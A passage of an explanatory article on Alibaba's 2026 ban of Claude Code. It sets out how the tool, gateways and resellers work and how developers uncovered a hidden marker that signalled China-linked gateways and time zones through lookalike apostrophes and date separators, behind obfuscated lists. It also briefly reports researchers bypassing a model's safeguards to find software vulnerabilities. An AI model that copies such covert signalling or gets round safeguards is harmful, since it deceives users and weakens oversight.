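# Alibaba's ban on Claude Code

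## Claude Code and its users in China

In July 2026 the Chinese technology company Alibaba told its employees to stop using Claude Code, a coding agent made by the American AI company Anthropic. AsiaOne's *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says* (2026) reports that the order came days after developers found code in the tool that marked requests from users with links to China, and a few weeks after Anthropic accused Alibaba of extracting the abilities of its Claude models.

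Anthropic did not allow people or companies in China to use Claude Code. Many used it anyway, often through resellers and sometimes with their employers' help. An Anthropic employee described the hidden code as an experiment meant to prevent unauthorised resale and the copying of Anthropic's models.

### What Claude Code does on a computer

Claude Code is a program that developers run on their own machines, usually from the terminal, the window where programmers type commands. It works directly on the developer's files, whereas an ordinary chatbot returns code that a person must copy into place. A Claude model on a remote server does the reasoning and uses the local program to read and edit files and run commands.

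Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of a developer who types "fix the failing tests". The program runs the tests, searches for the relevant source files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again. It sends the result of each step, such as the error messages, to the model, which picks the next step, so a short instruction can set off dozens of actions.

Claude Code needs wide access to do this work. Once a developer starts it in a folder, it can read the files in that folder and its subfolders, along with the project's recent changes. Through the terminal it can run any command the developer could, including ones that install software or send code to another server. In a company, the folder may hold unreleased products, and sometimes passwords left in a configuration file. *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic's anti-surveillance stance* (Belanger, 2026)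 quotes Thereallo, the web developer who exposed the hidden code, as saying that "coding agents already live on the wrong side of a scary boundary".

Permissions limit what the model can do without asking. In Manual mode, the developer must approve each file edit and most commands. The model can read and search inside the project folder without approval, according to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, and can also run certain read-only commands. Reading a file outside the folder triggers a prompt. Developers can loosen these rules by choosing a mode that accepts file edits automatically. Another, auto mode, leaves most decisions to a classifier, an automated filter that blocks actions it rates as risky. By late 2026, Anthropic had made auto mode the default for interactive terminal sessions. Illinois Tech's *Claude Code*, a university guide, describes an option that turns off all approval prompts.

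These permissions cover what the model does with its tools, but the user gets no prompt to approve what the program itself writes into the messages it sends. A developer who approves every edit and command by hand still has to trust the rest of the program's behaviour. A hidden function in Claude Code therefore matters more than the same function would in a calculator app, even if the function does little.

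### The path of a request

When a developer types an instruction, Claude Code sends it to the model along with the conversation so far, the contents of files it has read, the output of commands, and a system prompt. The system prompt, which the user normally does not see, contains standing instructions for the model and background facts such as the date.

Without a gateway, Claude Code sends the bundle directly to Anthropic over the internet. The model returns either an answer or an instruction to use a tool. Claude Code carries out the instruction on the developer's machine, adds the result to the bundle and sends a new request. This repeats until the task is finished, and every request includes the system prompt.

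A gateway is a server that stands between Claude Code and the model. Companies have ordinary reasons to run one, which Anthropic's *Run Claude Code through a gateway* sets out: a single place for logins, budgets and audit records. With a gateway in place, the request takes these steps:

1. Claude Code sends the request to the gateway, with a credential that the gateway issued to that developer.
2. The gateway checks who the developer is and applies the company's rules on access and spending.
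3. The gateway forwards the request under the company's own credential, either to Anthropic or to a cloud provider that offers Claude, such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft.
4. The reply comes back through the gateway to the developer's machine.

Claude Code sends requests to Anthropic's own address unless a developer enters a different one, such as a gateway's, in the ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL setting. A developer can do this without a gateway credential, in which case requests pass through the gateway but the developer still pays for them through their own Claude subscription. A changed address is therefore weak evidence that somebody is breaking Anthropic's rules.

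Gateways hide information from both Claude Code and Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code gateway compatibility guide*, Claude Code treats the gateway as if it were Anthropic's server and cannot detect where it forwards requests. The gateway might send them to Anthropic, a cloud provider or another company's model, although Anthropic does not support the last arrangement. Resellers also run gateways, and Anthropic then sees the network address of the reseller's server instead of the customer's, as the researcher Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab points out. Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (2026) examines this trade at length.

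Gateways normally forward the content of a request to Anthropic unchanged. In its guide, Anthropic tells gateway operators not to alter the fields of the request body, because new versions of Claude Code may depend on them. Anything that Claude Code writes into the system prompt on the developer's machine can therefore reach Anthropic even when the sender's address does not. The hidden code used this route to send its signal, the marker.

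### Distillation

Anthropic says it worries that disguised traffic is used for distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. For example, a laboratory that wants a small model to repair software could send 100,000 faulty programs to a stronger model and store each repaired version with its explanation. It would then train the small model on these pairs until it produced similar answers when given faulty programs. The laboratory would get some of the stronger model's skill for much less than it would cost to develop independently.

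Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions for customers. Anthropic objects to competitors distilling Claude, which breaches its terms of use, though Belanger notes that distillation is not illegal.

A single request rarely reveals the practice. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning, which any business customer might send. The company becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations of that prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Anthropic has to work out which accounts belong together and who is behind them to see such a pattern. A reseller's gateway makes both harder because it mixes the traffic of many customers.

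### Anthropic's exclusion of China

Anthropic's terms of service bar use from certain regions, including China. Some Chinese companies kept their access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere until Anthropic prohibited this on 4 September 2025 in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). The new rule excludes any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of an unsupported region, wherever it operates. This includes entities more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such regions. A Singapore firm that is 60% owned by a Beijing company is therefore excluded. A firm with a 30% Beijing shareholder falls below the threshold, though the broader wording about control might still exclude it.

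Anthropic gave two main reasons for its decision. It argued that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that their use of Claude could end up serving military and intelligence purposes. It also feared that they would use Claude to speed up their own AI development, including through distillation. An Anthropic executive put the lost revenue in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025).

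Well before July 2026, Anthropic's terms already barred Alibaba's staff from using Claude Code, which Alibaba later banned itself. The regional rule excluded the company because it has its headquarters in Hangzhou, and the ownership rule excluded its majority-owned subsidiaries abroad. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* listed Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent among the firms that the ownership rule could affect.

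Enforcement grew stricter during 2026. In April Anthropic began asking some customers for a government-issued photo ID and a picture of themselves. A founder of a Beijing start-up told The Information (*Anthropic’s ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders*) that he had lost access to Claude Code that same week. He did not know whether the new checks were the cause, and he switched to Codex, OpenAI's rival tool. OpenAI also excludes customers in China but did not require such identification. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026), an updated Anthropic policy that took effect on 12 November again made access depend on both location and ownership. The results looked uneven, as some users reported that Anthropic had closed their accounts after they showed a Chinese passport, while others passed the ID check and kept their access.

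In June 2026 the US government briefly imposed a much wider restriction, unrelated to Anthropic's own China policy. Anthropic had released two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. Three days later the government placed export controls on both, after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. The order required Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to the models, both inside and outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality on the spot, so it suspended both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The company then trained a new filter against the technique. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable 5 returned the next day, as Bove (2026) also reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government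 standoff*. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, at first returned only for a set of US organisations, and Anthropic's exclusion of China did not change.

### The resale market and the tool's popularity

Demand for Claude in China has created a trade in unauthorised access, run by businesses that Chinese developers call "transfer stations". They sell Claude by the token, the unit of text AI companies use to measure usage. Qian found that tokens priced at $1 by Anthropic typically sold for 1 yuan, about 14 US cents, and put the discount across the market at 70% to 90%. Belanger reports that The Washington Post found $100-a-month subscriptions on sale for as little as $12, and access to Claude's free models for $1 a month.

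According to Qian, the buyers include professors, students, hobbyists, independent developers and companies. The sellers operate fairly openly, even though Chinese rules on registering AI services do not permit the business either. An occupant of an ordinary office building in Beijing's Haidian district told The Information that six of its roughly 30 tenants sold access to Claude (*How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*). IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* reported in October 2026, after Alibaba's order, that the trade had expanded rapidly.

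*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited 17 unofficial services that resell access to leading models and found that some supplied a different model from the one they advertised. Qian cites one service from the study that sold Google's "Gemini-2.5" but scored 37% on a medical test, compared with about 84% for the official version. Resellers can also keep a copy of everything that passes through their servers, which for a coding agent may include a customer's source code. Chinese developers told Qian that some operators sell these records as training data. Qian could not verify how common this is, but if it happens, a programmer looking for a cheap coding tool may be supplying material for distillation without knowing it.

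Nobody has published a reliable count of Claude Code's users in China, but one revenue figure gives a rough upper limit. TMTPost's *Claude封号简史* ("a brief history of Claude account bans") reports that Anthropic, in its share prospectus, attributed about 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 to customers it later found in breach of its rules. TMTPost calculated this at $1.65 billion to $2.31 billion and assumed that Chinese users accounted for a large part. The Chinese share could be far smaller, because the percentage covers breaches of every kind in every country. The percentage also excludes any users Anthropic never caught.

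The other evidence is anecdotal, but all of it suggests that Claude is popular with programmers in China. WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions* reports that engineers at several Chinese technology companies said they preferred Claude to Chinese models for writing code. The writer Afra Wang met a few dozen AI developers in and around Hangzhou and Shanghai in January 2026 and found none who used a Chinese coding tool. Claude was the model they mentioned most, though Wang acknowledged that there may have been some confirmation bias. ChinAI's *Claude Code's Future in China?* (2026), by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, quotes Wang's impressions and a widely read post from the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu. The post, apparently by an industry insider, described large companies that could not buy Claude Code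 officially but ignored their programmers' use of it and in some cases reimbursed them.

Reporting by the Financial Times supports that description. Ant, the payments company affiliated with Alibaba, gave employees corporate Claude accounts, according to the summary in OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*. *Anthropic targets loopholes used by Chinese firms to access Claude, FT reports* (2026) adds that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reimbursed engineers. The evidence for Alibaba itself is thinner and comes from a reader's comment on Ding's newsletter. The reader recalled Alibaba employees saying, about a year before the ban, that they could use Claude through an internal platform that kept it off their computers. When news of the ban broke, the reader asked them why anyone had needed Claude Code as well, and they answered that running it on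 their own work machines was much more convenient.

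## What Alibaba ordered and how it became known

Alibaba announced the ban to staff in an internal notice on Thursday 2 July 2026. Reporters at the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper that Alibaba owns, saw the notice and quoted one sentence of it the next day in Shen and Jiang's *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns* (2026). Alibaba wrote that Claude Code "was recently discovered to carry back-door risks" and that, after an evaluation, it had put the tool on "a list of high-risk software with security vulnerabilities". All staff would have to stop using Claude Code in the office from Friday 10 July.

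The quoted sentence gives a reason for the ban but does not describe the risk, the evaluation or who carried it out. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Alibaba meant the hidden code behind the marker. The dates make this very likely, as Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba bans Anthropic's Claude Code after an alleged hidden China-detection backdoor* traces the code's exposure to a Reddit post of 30 June, two days before the notice.

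The South China Morning Post disclosed in its article that Alibaba owns it. This may have helped its reporters see the notice, and it is a reason to be careful with the paper's framing. The headline uses the word "spyware", which is stronger than any word in the quoted sentence. The quotation looks reliable because insiders had given other outlets nearly the same sentence in Chinese hours earlier.

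### How the news came out

Yicai, a Shanghai financial news outlet, reported the ban on the afternoon of Friday 3 July. *阿里内部全面禁用Claude Code* (2026) ("Alibaba bans Claude Code throughout the company") cited an Alibaba insider, who said that the company had put Claude Code on its high-risk list after a comprehensive evaluation and would bar it "in the office environment" from 10 July. Alibaba recommended its own coding tool, Qoder, as a replacement.

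Other Chinese outlets published the same two sentences almost word for word. Wallstreetcn's *因存在植入后门风险，阿里内部全面禁用Claude Code* (2026) ("Alibaba bans Claude Code internally over risk of an implanted backdoor") took them from the technology outlet Hard AI and appeared five minutes before Yicai's report. TMTPost took them from the STAR Market Daily and published them three minutes after Yicai. The sentences also follow the notice closely, from the recent discovery to the comprehensive evaluation to the list. One person probably sent the same summary of the notice to several reporters. If so, the reports are a single piece of evidence, though one that closely matches the notice.

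Reuters' first short report, Baptista and Pan's *Alibaba to ban Claude Code in workplace over alleged backdoor risks* (2026), credits Yicai with the news and cites one source of its own, described as familiar with the matter. In a fuller story later that day, Reuters cited a person familiar with the order, possibly the same source. Reuters did not claim in either report to have seen the notice.

TechRadar's *Alibaba is banning its workers from using Claude Code*, published on 6 July 2026, has no source of its own for the order. TechRadar writes that Anthropic "stated" the purpose of the marker, but the statement came from an Anthropic employee's post on X. TechRadar then writes that neither company has commented publicly.

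The outlets also differ on where the ban applies. Yicai's insider spoke of the "office environment" (办公环境), which can mean either the premises or the computers and networks that people use for work. Reuters wrote "workspace environments" and later "at work", while Tom's Hardware wrote "for all work purposes". A ban on office use might not cover a programmer who writes Alibaba's code at home on a private laptop, but a ban on use for work would.

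### Claude Code alone, or every Claude model

Reports disagree more about what staff had to give up. Several outlets said Alibaba had ordered employees to remove all of Anthropic's products, including its models.

The earliest report of this wider order comes from Zhidongxi, a Chinese technology site. In *消息称阿里全面禁用Claude，禁令于7月10日正式生效* (2026) ("Alibaba said to ban Claude entirely, with effect from 10 July"), its reporter Li Shuiqing wrote that the site had "exclusively learned" that Alibaba had told all staff to uninstall Anthropic's products, including Claude Code and the Sonnet, Opus and Fable model families. Li quoted no document and did not describe the source for this part of the story. The financial site JRJ relayed the report at 13:33 in *传阿里全面禁用Claude* (2026) ("Alibaba rumoured to ban Claude entirely"), 46 minutes before Yicai published the narrower version.

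Caixin, a Chinese business publication, also reported the wider order that day, both in Chinese, in *阿里将全面禁用Anthropic编程模型 后者此前承认隐藏代码监控账号* (2026) ("Alibaba to ban Anthropic's programming models entirely; Anthropic earlier admitted hidden code monitoring accounts"), and in English, in *Alibaba Bans Staff From Using Anthropic AI Tools Over Security Concerns* (2026). The Information appears to have reported it too. *Alibaba reportedly bans Claude Code for employees, citing security concerns* (Hsiao, 2026) credits Yicai, The Information and Reuters jointly with reporting that staff must stop using Claude Code and "remove Claude models from company computers". Yicai's insider and Reuters' source mentioned only Claude Code, so the second instruction presumably comes from The Information.

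| Account | Published (Beijing time) | Stated basis | What staff had to stop using or remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhidongxi | 3 July, by 13:33 | "Exclusively learned" | Claude Code and Anthropic's models |
| Yicai | 3 July, 14:19 | One Alibaba insider | Claude Code |
| Reuters | 3 July, afternoon | One person familiar with the order | Claude Code |
| Caixin | 3 July, 17:30 | One Alibaba insider | Claude Code and Anthropic's models |
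| South China Morning Post | 3 July, 22:15 | The notice, and people familiar with the matter | Claude Code |
| The Information | By 6 July | Unnamed sources | Apparently Claude models on company computers |
| TechRadar | 6 July | Other outlets' reports | Claude Code |

Caixin offers the best support for the wider version, but its two reports attribute it differently. In the Chinese report, an insider confirms that Alibaba will ban Claude Code and has put it on the high-risk list. The next paragraph gives the instruction to uninstall all Anthropic models without a source, in wording close to Zhidongxi's. The English report, published almost six hours later, attributes both the ban and the instruction to the same insider. Caixin may have gone back to the insider for confirmation, or an editor may have simplified the attribution.

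An insider who responded to the reports of a Claude ban also neither confirmed nor denied the wider order. Ifeng, a Chinese news portal, published the response at 14:30 in *阿里为何禁用Claude？ 内部回应来了* (2026) ("Why is Alibaba banning Claude? An internal response"). The insider repeated the text that Yicai had, which concerns only Claude Code. Ifeng printed Zhidongxi's account of the wider order underneath.

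Later articles often merged the two versions. Zhang (2026), in *正面硬刚Anthropic？* ("Taking on Anthropic head-on?"), a longer piece on Wallstreetcn, moves from Hard AI's report to the removal of Sonnet, Opus and Fable without mentioning Zhidongxi. A reader would conclude that Hard AI's insider had described both, although Hard AI's report covered only Claude Code. Tom's Hardware more carefully attributes the wider order to Chinese outlets citing insiders. By 8 July the wider version had become a hashtag, "all Alibaba staff uninstall Claude", on a post about a Chinese government alert over Claude Code. The 21st Century Business Herald reported the alert in *工信部：AI编程工具Claude Code存在安全后门隐患* (2026) ("Industry ministry: AI coding tool Claude Code has a hidden backdoor danger").

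Taken literally, the wider order makes little technical sense, because Claude models run on remote servers and staff had none to remove from their work computers. Alibaba could have told staff to delete Anthropic's other apps and stop selecting Claude models in other companies' tools, but that would have gone well beyond the quoted notice. If Alibaba banned only Claude Code, programmers could still have used Claude in a browser or through another coding tool.

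The ban on Claude Code is documented in a notice, but reports of the wider order rely on unnamed people. The South China Morning Post quoted one sentence of the notice, and the rest may include the wider order. A department might also have sent its own instruction, or managers might have told their teams to remove everything from Anthropic to be safe. Zhidongxi, Caixin and apparently The Information all reported something of the kind, so at least some staff plausibly received such an instruction. Whether it applied to the whole company remains uncertain.

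The accounts also differ on how firmly Alibaba steered staff towards Qoder. Yicai's insider said that the company "recommended" the tool, while Reuters' source said that employees "were being told to use" it. Caixin reported in English that Alibaba required them to switch. The Chinese text that several outlets received uses the word for "recommend" (推荐), so Yicai's version is probably the closest to what Alibaba wrote.

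### What the two companies said

Alibaba made no public statement about the ban in the first days and did not immediately respond to Reuters or to its own newspaper. The insider's text that circulated among Chinese outlets reads much like a prepared company statement, but none attributed it to a spokesperson.

Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters either, and Tom's Hardware reported that it had issued no formal statement about the hidden code. The only explanation came from Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, who posted on X on 30 June, before the ban, that the code was an experiment.

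With no official account of Alibaba's motives, the press turned to outsiders. *列入“黑名单”，阿里为什么全面禁用Claude Code ？* (2026) ("Blacklisted: why is Alibaba banning Claude Code entirely?"), published by Yicai, interviewed Guo Tao, an investor and AI specialist. Guo argued that Anthropic's accusation of distillation, its marking of Chinese users and its account closures had exposed Alibaba's research data to leaks and tracing. In Chinese this reads as Guo's analysis, but Yicai's English version, *Alibaba Is Said to Ban Staff From Using Claude Code* (Chen, 2026), reports Guo as saying that Alibaba itself "concluded" this and therefore imposed the ban. Neither article indicates that Guo knew of the company's deliberations.

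### What the ban added to Anthropic's rules

Zhidongxi called Alibaba's order a "reverse ban" (反向禁用), and ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Prohibits Employees from Using Anthropic's Claude Code* (2026) also reported it alongside Anthropic's existing exclusion of Chinese companies.

The order still changed the position of Alibaba's programmers. Using Claude Code already broke Anthropic's terms, and from 10 July it also broke their employer's rules. Anthropic has trouble finding users behind a reseller's gateway, whereas Alibaba employs the programmers and manages their work computers. Before July, Alibaba had approved of their using Claude Code and often paid for it. *Alibaba is currently pushing forward with an internal plan* (2026) reported in March that the plan let employees claim back the cost of outside tools, and Zhidongxi's sources said that staff could freely choose Claude among other foreign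 models.

The two bans also cover different things. Anthropic restricts who may be its customer, whereas Alibaba put a program, Claude Code, on a list. Read literally, Alibaba's notice forbids using Claude Code even when a gateway passes its requests to one of Alibaba's own Qwen models and no Claude model is involved.

Alibaba's ban rests on security, so a change of policy at Anthropic would not lift it. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic's developers merged a change on 1 July that removed the marker. Alibaba issued its notice the next day and still let the ban take effect on 10 July. It may not have known that the code was being removed, or it may no longer have trusted the tool, since removing one hidden function does not guarantee that the next version will contain none.

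It is unclear how much Claude use the order stopped. Zhidongxi reported that Anthropic closed many Chinese users' accounts, including team accounts, without warning in late June and early July, so some Alibaba programmers may have lost access before their employer's deadline. Others had alternatives, since Zhidongxi's sources said staff used OpenAI's Codex heavily, along with Claude Code and Qoder. Zhidongxi described the order as cutting off Claude and did not mention a ban on Codex or Google's Gemini.

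Reuters and Yicai did not report how Alibaba would check computers, what penalty an employee would face or whether the order covered affiliates such as Ant. On 10 July, IT168's *Claude Code内置监控后门引发信任崩塌* (2026) ("Claude Code's built-in monitoring backdoor causes a collapse of trust") repeated that the ban began that day and applied to all work. TechNews 科技新報's *阿里巴巴一刀切斷 Claude Code，中國 AI 走向主權控制新階段* (2026) ("Alibaba cuts off Claude Code at a stroke as Chinese AI enters a new phase of sovereign control"), a Taiwanese commentary of 27 July, described it as a ban on using Claude Code on company computers. These accounts end in July, so they do not establish whether the ban still stood in December.

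## How the hidden marker in Claude Code worked

The marker was a change of punctuation in the line of the system prompt that gives the date, such as "Today's date is 2026-06-30." On computers that sent their requests to a gateway, Claude Code could replace the apostrophe in "Today's" with a lookalike character and the hyphens in the date with slashes. The apostrophe showed whether the gateway's address matched either of two hidden lists, and the slashes showed that the computer was set to a Chinese time zone.

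### How developers found it

The first public account was probably a post on 30 June 2026 on r/ClaudeAI, a Reddit forum for users of Anthropic's models. LegitMichel777 titled it "Anthropic embedded spyware in Claude Code — and attempted to hide it from you", which KOCPC (2026), a Taiwanese technology site, reproduces.

LegitMichel777 found the undocumented code by accident. According to KOCPC, which relied on a report by Cybernews, the user noticed that version 2.1.196 disabled a feature called Remote Control behind a proxy, or gateway, and then reverse-engineered the program to see what its code did. Remote Control lets a developer follow a session from a phone or browser. Anthropic had announced the change in its public changelog on 29 June, writing that the feature would no longer work when ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL pointed to a server that was not Anthropic's own.

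The web developer Thereallo published a second analysis, *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests* (2026), the same day. Thereallo describes examining a local copy of version 2.1.196 for privacy reasons and reproduces the relevant functions in readable form. The copy carried Anthropic's digital signature, dated 29 June, which makes it very unlikely that somebody else had inserted the code. Thereallo's computer did not use a gateway, so it would have sent the ordinary date line.

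Sources disagree about who first exposed the code. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* (2026) names LegitMichel777, while Agentpedia's *The Claude Code Hidden-Signal Story, Explained* (2026) treats Thereallo's article as the original. The disagreement matters little here because LegitMichel777 and Thereallo described the same mechanism.

The security researcher Adnane Khan soon checked the claims, found the code in versions 2.1.193, 2.1.195 and 2.1.196, and judged the claims "verified true in every material particular", as Agentpedia reports. *Did Anthropic secretly monitor Chinese Claude Code users?* (2026) mentions a verification report on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that covers the same three versions and is presumably Khan's. A developer also filed a public complaint, issue #72518, in Anthropic's GitHub repository for Claude Code, describing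 the behaviour as "covert environment fingerprinting" and calling it unacceptable without disclosure and consent.

In *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers*, the software developer Vincent Schmalbach (2026) compared older and newer releases and rebuilt the function to see what it produced. Schmalbach worked on the Linux version, whereas Thereallo's signature is in Apple's format, so the code was not limited to one operating system.

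Anthropic engineer Shihipar confirmed that the code existed and did not dispute the technical details, according to 屠 (2026) in *偷藏3个月，Anthropic删除识别“中国AI”的隐藏代码* ("Hidden for three months: Anthropic deletes the concealed code that identified 'Chinese AI'").

### The steps in the code

Claude Code ran the check while it assembled the background facts for the system prompt:

1. It read the ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL setting. If the setting was empty or pointed to api.anthropic.com, the program wrote the ordinary date line and stopped there.
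2. Otherwise it took the hostname from the address. In https://proxy.example.com/v1, for example, the hostname is proxy.example.com.
3. It compared the hostname with a list of 147 domains.
4. It searched the hostname for any of 11 keywords.
5. It checked whether the computer's time zone was Asia/Shanghai or Asia/Urumqi, the two standard settings for mainland China.
6. It chose an apostrophe according to the two list checks and a date separator according to the time zone, and wrote the line.

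For most users, the process ended at the first step because they connected to Anthropic directly. A programmer in Shanghai who connected directly sent the same date line as one in Chicago.

Unlike the other list, the domain list matched a hostname if it was identical to an entry or ended with a dot followed by that entry. The entry baidu.com therefore covered api.baidu.com but not notbaidu.com. The first entry was "cn", which matched every address under China's national domain and made later entries such as antgroup-inc.cn redundant.

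The keyword check looked for a match anywhere in the hostname. The keyword "deepseek" matched api.deepseek.com, the address of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, but it would also have matched a university's test server at deepseek-trial.example.edu. Matching this way made the check better at catching unfamiliar addresses but also more likely to flag harmless ones.

The time-zone check ran for every gateway, so a programmer in Shanghai whose gateway's hostname was on neither list still sent a date with slashes. The check compared time-zone names rather than clock times, so a computer set to Hong Kong or Taipei did not count as Chinese even though its clock shows the same time as one in Shanghai.

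### What was on the lists

Thereallo and Schmalbach both print extracts from the domain list. It included large Chinese internet companies such as Baidu, ByteDance, JD.com and Bilibili, AI developers such as Moonshot and StepFun, and cloud services. Many other entries look like resellers or gateway services, including anyrouter.top, claude-opus.top and claude-code-hub.app.

A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, called the mixture "pretty random" because it put AI laboratories and dubious resellers next to consumer sites such as Baidu and the social network Xiaohongshu. The commenter suggested, as a partial explanation, that Chinese companies may give their programmers access to Claude through a gateway on the internal network, in which case the setting in Claude Code contains the company's own domain.

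The entries for Alibaba fit that explanation. They included alibaba-inc.com, which the company uses for its staff rather than its shopping sites, and aliyuncs.com, which belongs to its cloud business. The list also contained alipay.com and antgroup-inc.cn, which belong to Alibaba's affiliate Ant. Whoever compiled the list evidently expected that requests might come from inside these companies. For Alibaba's management, this meant that a program on its programmers' computers contained a hidden check for the company's own network addresses.

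The keywords were deepseek, moonshot, minimax, xaminim, zhipu, bigmodel, baichuan, stepfun, 01ai, dashscope and volces. They refer to nine companies, since "xaminim" is "minimax" spelled backwards and BigModel is a platform run by Zhipu. Seven of the nine are AI developers. The others are Alibaba, whose cloud service for AI models is called DashScope, and ByteDance, whose cloud business uses the domain volces.com.

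A domain match meant only that Anthropic had put the domain on its list, since an address such as proxyai.com does not show where its operator or customers are. Some press accounts nevertheless describe a match as proof of a "Chinese domain". IT之家's *Anthropic回应Claude Code暗藏代码检测中国用户* (2026) ("Anthropic responds over hidden code in Claude Code that detects Chinese users") explains the corresponding apostrophe this way, although it also says the list contained many resale services.

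### The disguise

Searching the program for "alibaba" would not have found the list, because Anthropic had stored both lists under two layers of scrambling.

The inner layer was XOR, an operation that compares two numbers bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. Applying it twice with the same number restores the original. Claude Code used the number 91. Computers store the letter "c" as 99 and "n" as 110. XOR with 91 turns these into 56 and 53, the codes for "8" and "5", so the entry "cn" becomes "85".

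The outer layer was base64, a common way of writing any data with 64 ordinary characters. On its own, "85" becomes "ODU=" in base64. To read the lists, Claude Code decoded the base64, applied XOR with 91 again and split the result at the commas.

The disguise hid the lists from a casual text search but not from somebody who read the code. Encryption protects a text by keeping the key from people who should not read it, but Claude Code stored its key, the number 91, in the same file as the lists. Even without the number, a programmer could have tried all 256 possible values in an instant. Base64 has no key at all. Schmalbach likewise concludes that the disguise was "not serious encryption".

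The function names, such as Zup and edp, were short and meaningless because developers routinely shorten names to shrink a finished program's code. They were not part of the disguise, and the names in Claude Code changed from one release to the next.

### The eight possible date lines

Unicode, the standard that gives every written character a number, contains several characters that look like an apostrophe. Claude Code used four of them. The table shows each one's Unicode number, the bytes a computer sends for it, and the date line for 30 June 2026.

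| Hostname matched | Character in "Today's" | Bytes sent | Line in other time zones | Line in Asia/Shanghai or Asia/Urumqi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither list | Apostrophe, U+0027 | 27 | Today's date is 2026-06-30. | Today's date is 2026/06/30. |
| Domain list only | Right single quotation mark, U+2019 | E2 80 99 | Today’s date is 2026-06-30. | Today’s date is 2026/06/30. |
| Keyword list only | Modifier letter apostrophe, U+02BC | CA BC | Todayʼs date is 2026-06-30. | Todayʼs date is 2026/06/30. |
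| Both lists | Modifier letter prime, U+02B9 | CA B9 | Todayʹs date is 2026-06-30. | Todayʹs date is 2026/06/30. |

Four possible apostrophes and two possible separators give eight combinations, or three bits of information. One bit recorded whether the hostname was on the domain list, another whether it contained a keyword, and the third whether the computer was set to a Chinese time zone.

A person who saw the line would have had trouble telling the apostrophes apart, and both date formats are common. A server can easily detect the difference because it receives different bytes.

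The marker's three bits could not identify a person or even a company. A gateway at Baidu and one at Alibaba could produce the same line. The ordinary line was also ambiguous because it came both from users without a gateway and from users outside China's time zones whose gateway matched nothing. However, the functions that Thereallo published put the marked date next to other background facts, which could include the user's email address in plain text. Anthropic could presumably also connect a request with the account that paid for it, in which case the marker would have worked as a flag on that account.

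This way of sending information is steganography, because the line still gives the model the date as usual. Programs usually report such facts as telemetry, in labelled fields that an administrator can find, document and block. *Claude Code Backdoor, Hidden Tracker, What the Prompt Steganography Actually Did* (2026), by the security-software vendor Penligent, asks whether turning off telemetry in Claude Code also turned off the marker. Anthropic's documentation does not answer this question. The functions that Thereallo published do not check the telemetry setting, so changing it probably did not affect the marker.

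Another commenter on Hacker News argued that hiding the marker was useful because a dishonest gateway could easily remove or rewrite a labelled field but would first have to discover a hidden one. In November 2026 Anthropic added a labelled field, anthropic.custom_base_url, to the usage data that Claude Code can produce. Companies collect this data in their own monitoring systems, so it serves a different purpose from the hidden marker.

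### The marker on Alibaba's addresses

Suppose Alibaba ran an internal gateway at claude.alibaba-inc.com, an invented address. The hostname matches the domain list because it ends in .alibaba-inc.com, but it contains none of the 11 keywords, which included neither "alibaba" nor "claude". Claude Code would therefore have used the right single quotation mark, U+2019.

Alibaba's cloud business offers AI models at dashscope.aliyuncs.com. This address matches both the domain list, which included .aliyuncs.com, and the keyword "dashscope". The result is the modifier letter prime, U+02B9.

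| ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL points to | Computer set to Shanghai time | Computer set to Berlin time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own address | Today's date is 2026-06-30. (U+0027) | Today's date is 2026-06-30. (U+0027) |
| claude.alibaba-inc.com | Today’s date is 2026/06/30. (U+2019) | Today’s date is 2026-06-30. (U+2019) |
| dashscope.aliyuncs.com | Todayʹs date is 2026/06/30. (U+02B9) | Todayʹs date is 2026-06-30. (U+02B9) |

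An Alibaba programmer in Berlin would thus have sent the same apostrophe as a colleague in Hangzhou, but without the slashes, because the colleague's computer would normally be set to Shanghai time.

Other addresses under aliyuncs.com matched only the domain list unless they contained a keyword. Alibaba rents out its cloud services, so a user with such an address might have worked for one of its customers.

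Nobody has shown that Alibaba's staff actually sent marked requests. The Hacker News commenter who tried to explain the list recalled hearing from an Alibaba employee that the company had built a sealed-off cloud environment where programmers could use Claude Code without installing it on their work computers. A reader described a similar internal platform on Jeffrey Ding's newsletter. Both accounts are second-hand, and neither includes the address Claude Code sent its requests to. If that address was under alibaba-inc.com, every request from an affected version carried at least the changed apostrophe.

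### What the marker could not detect

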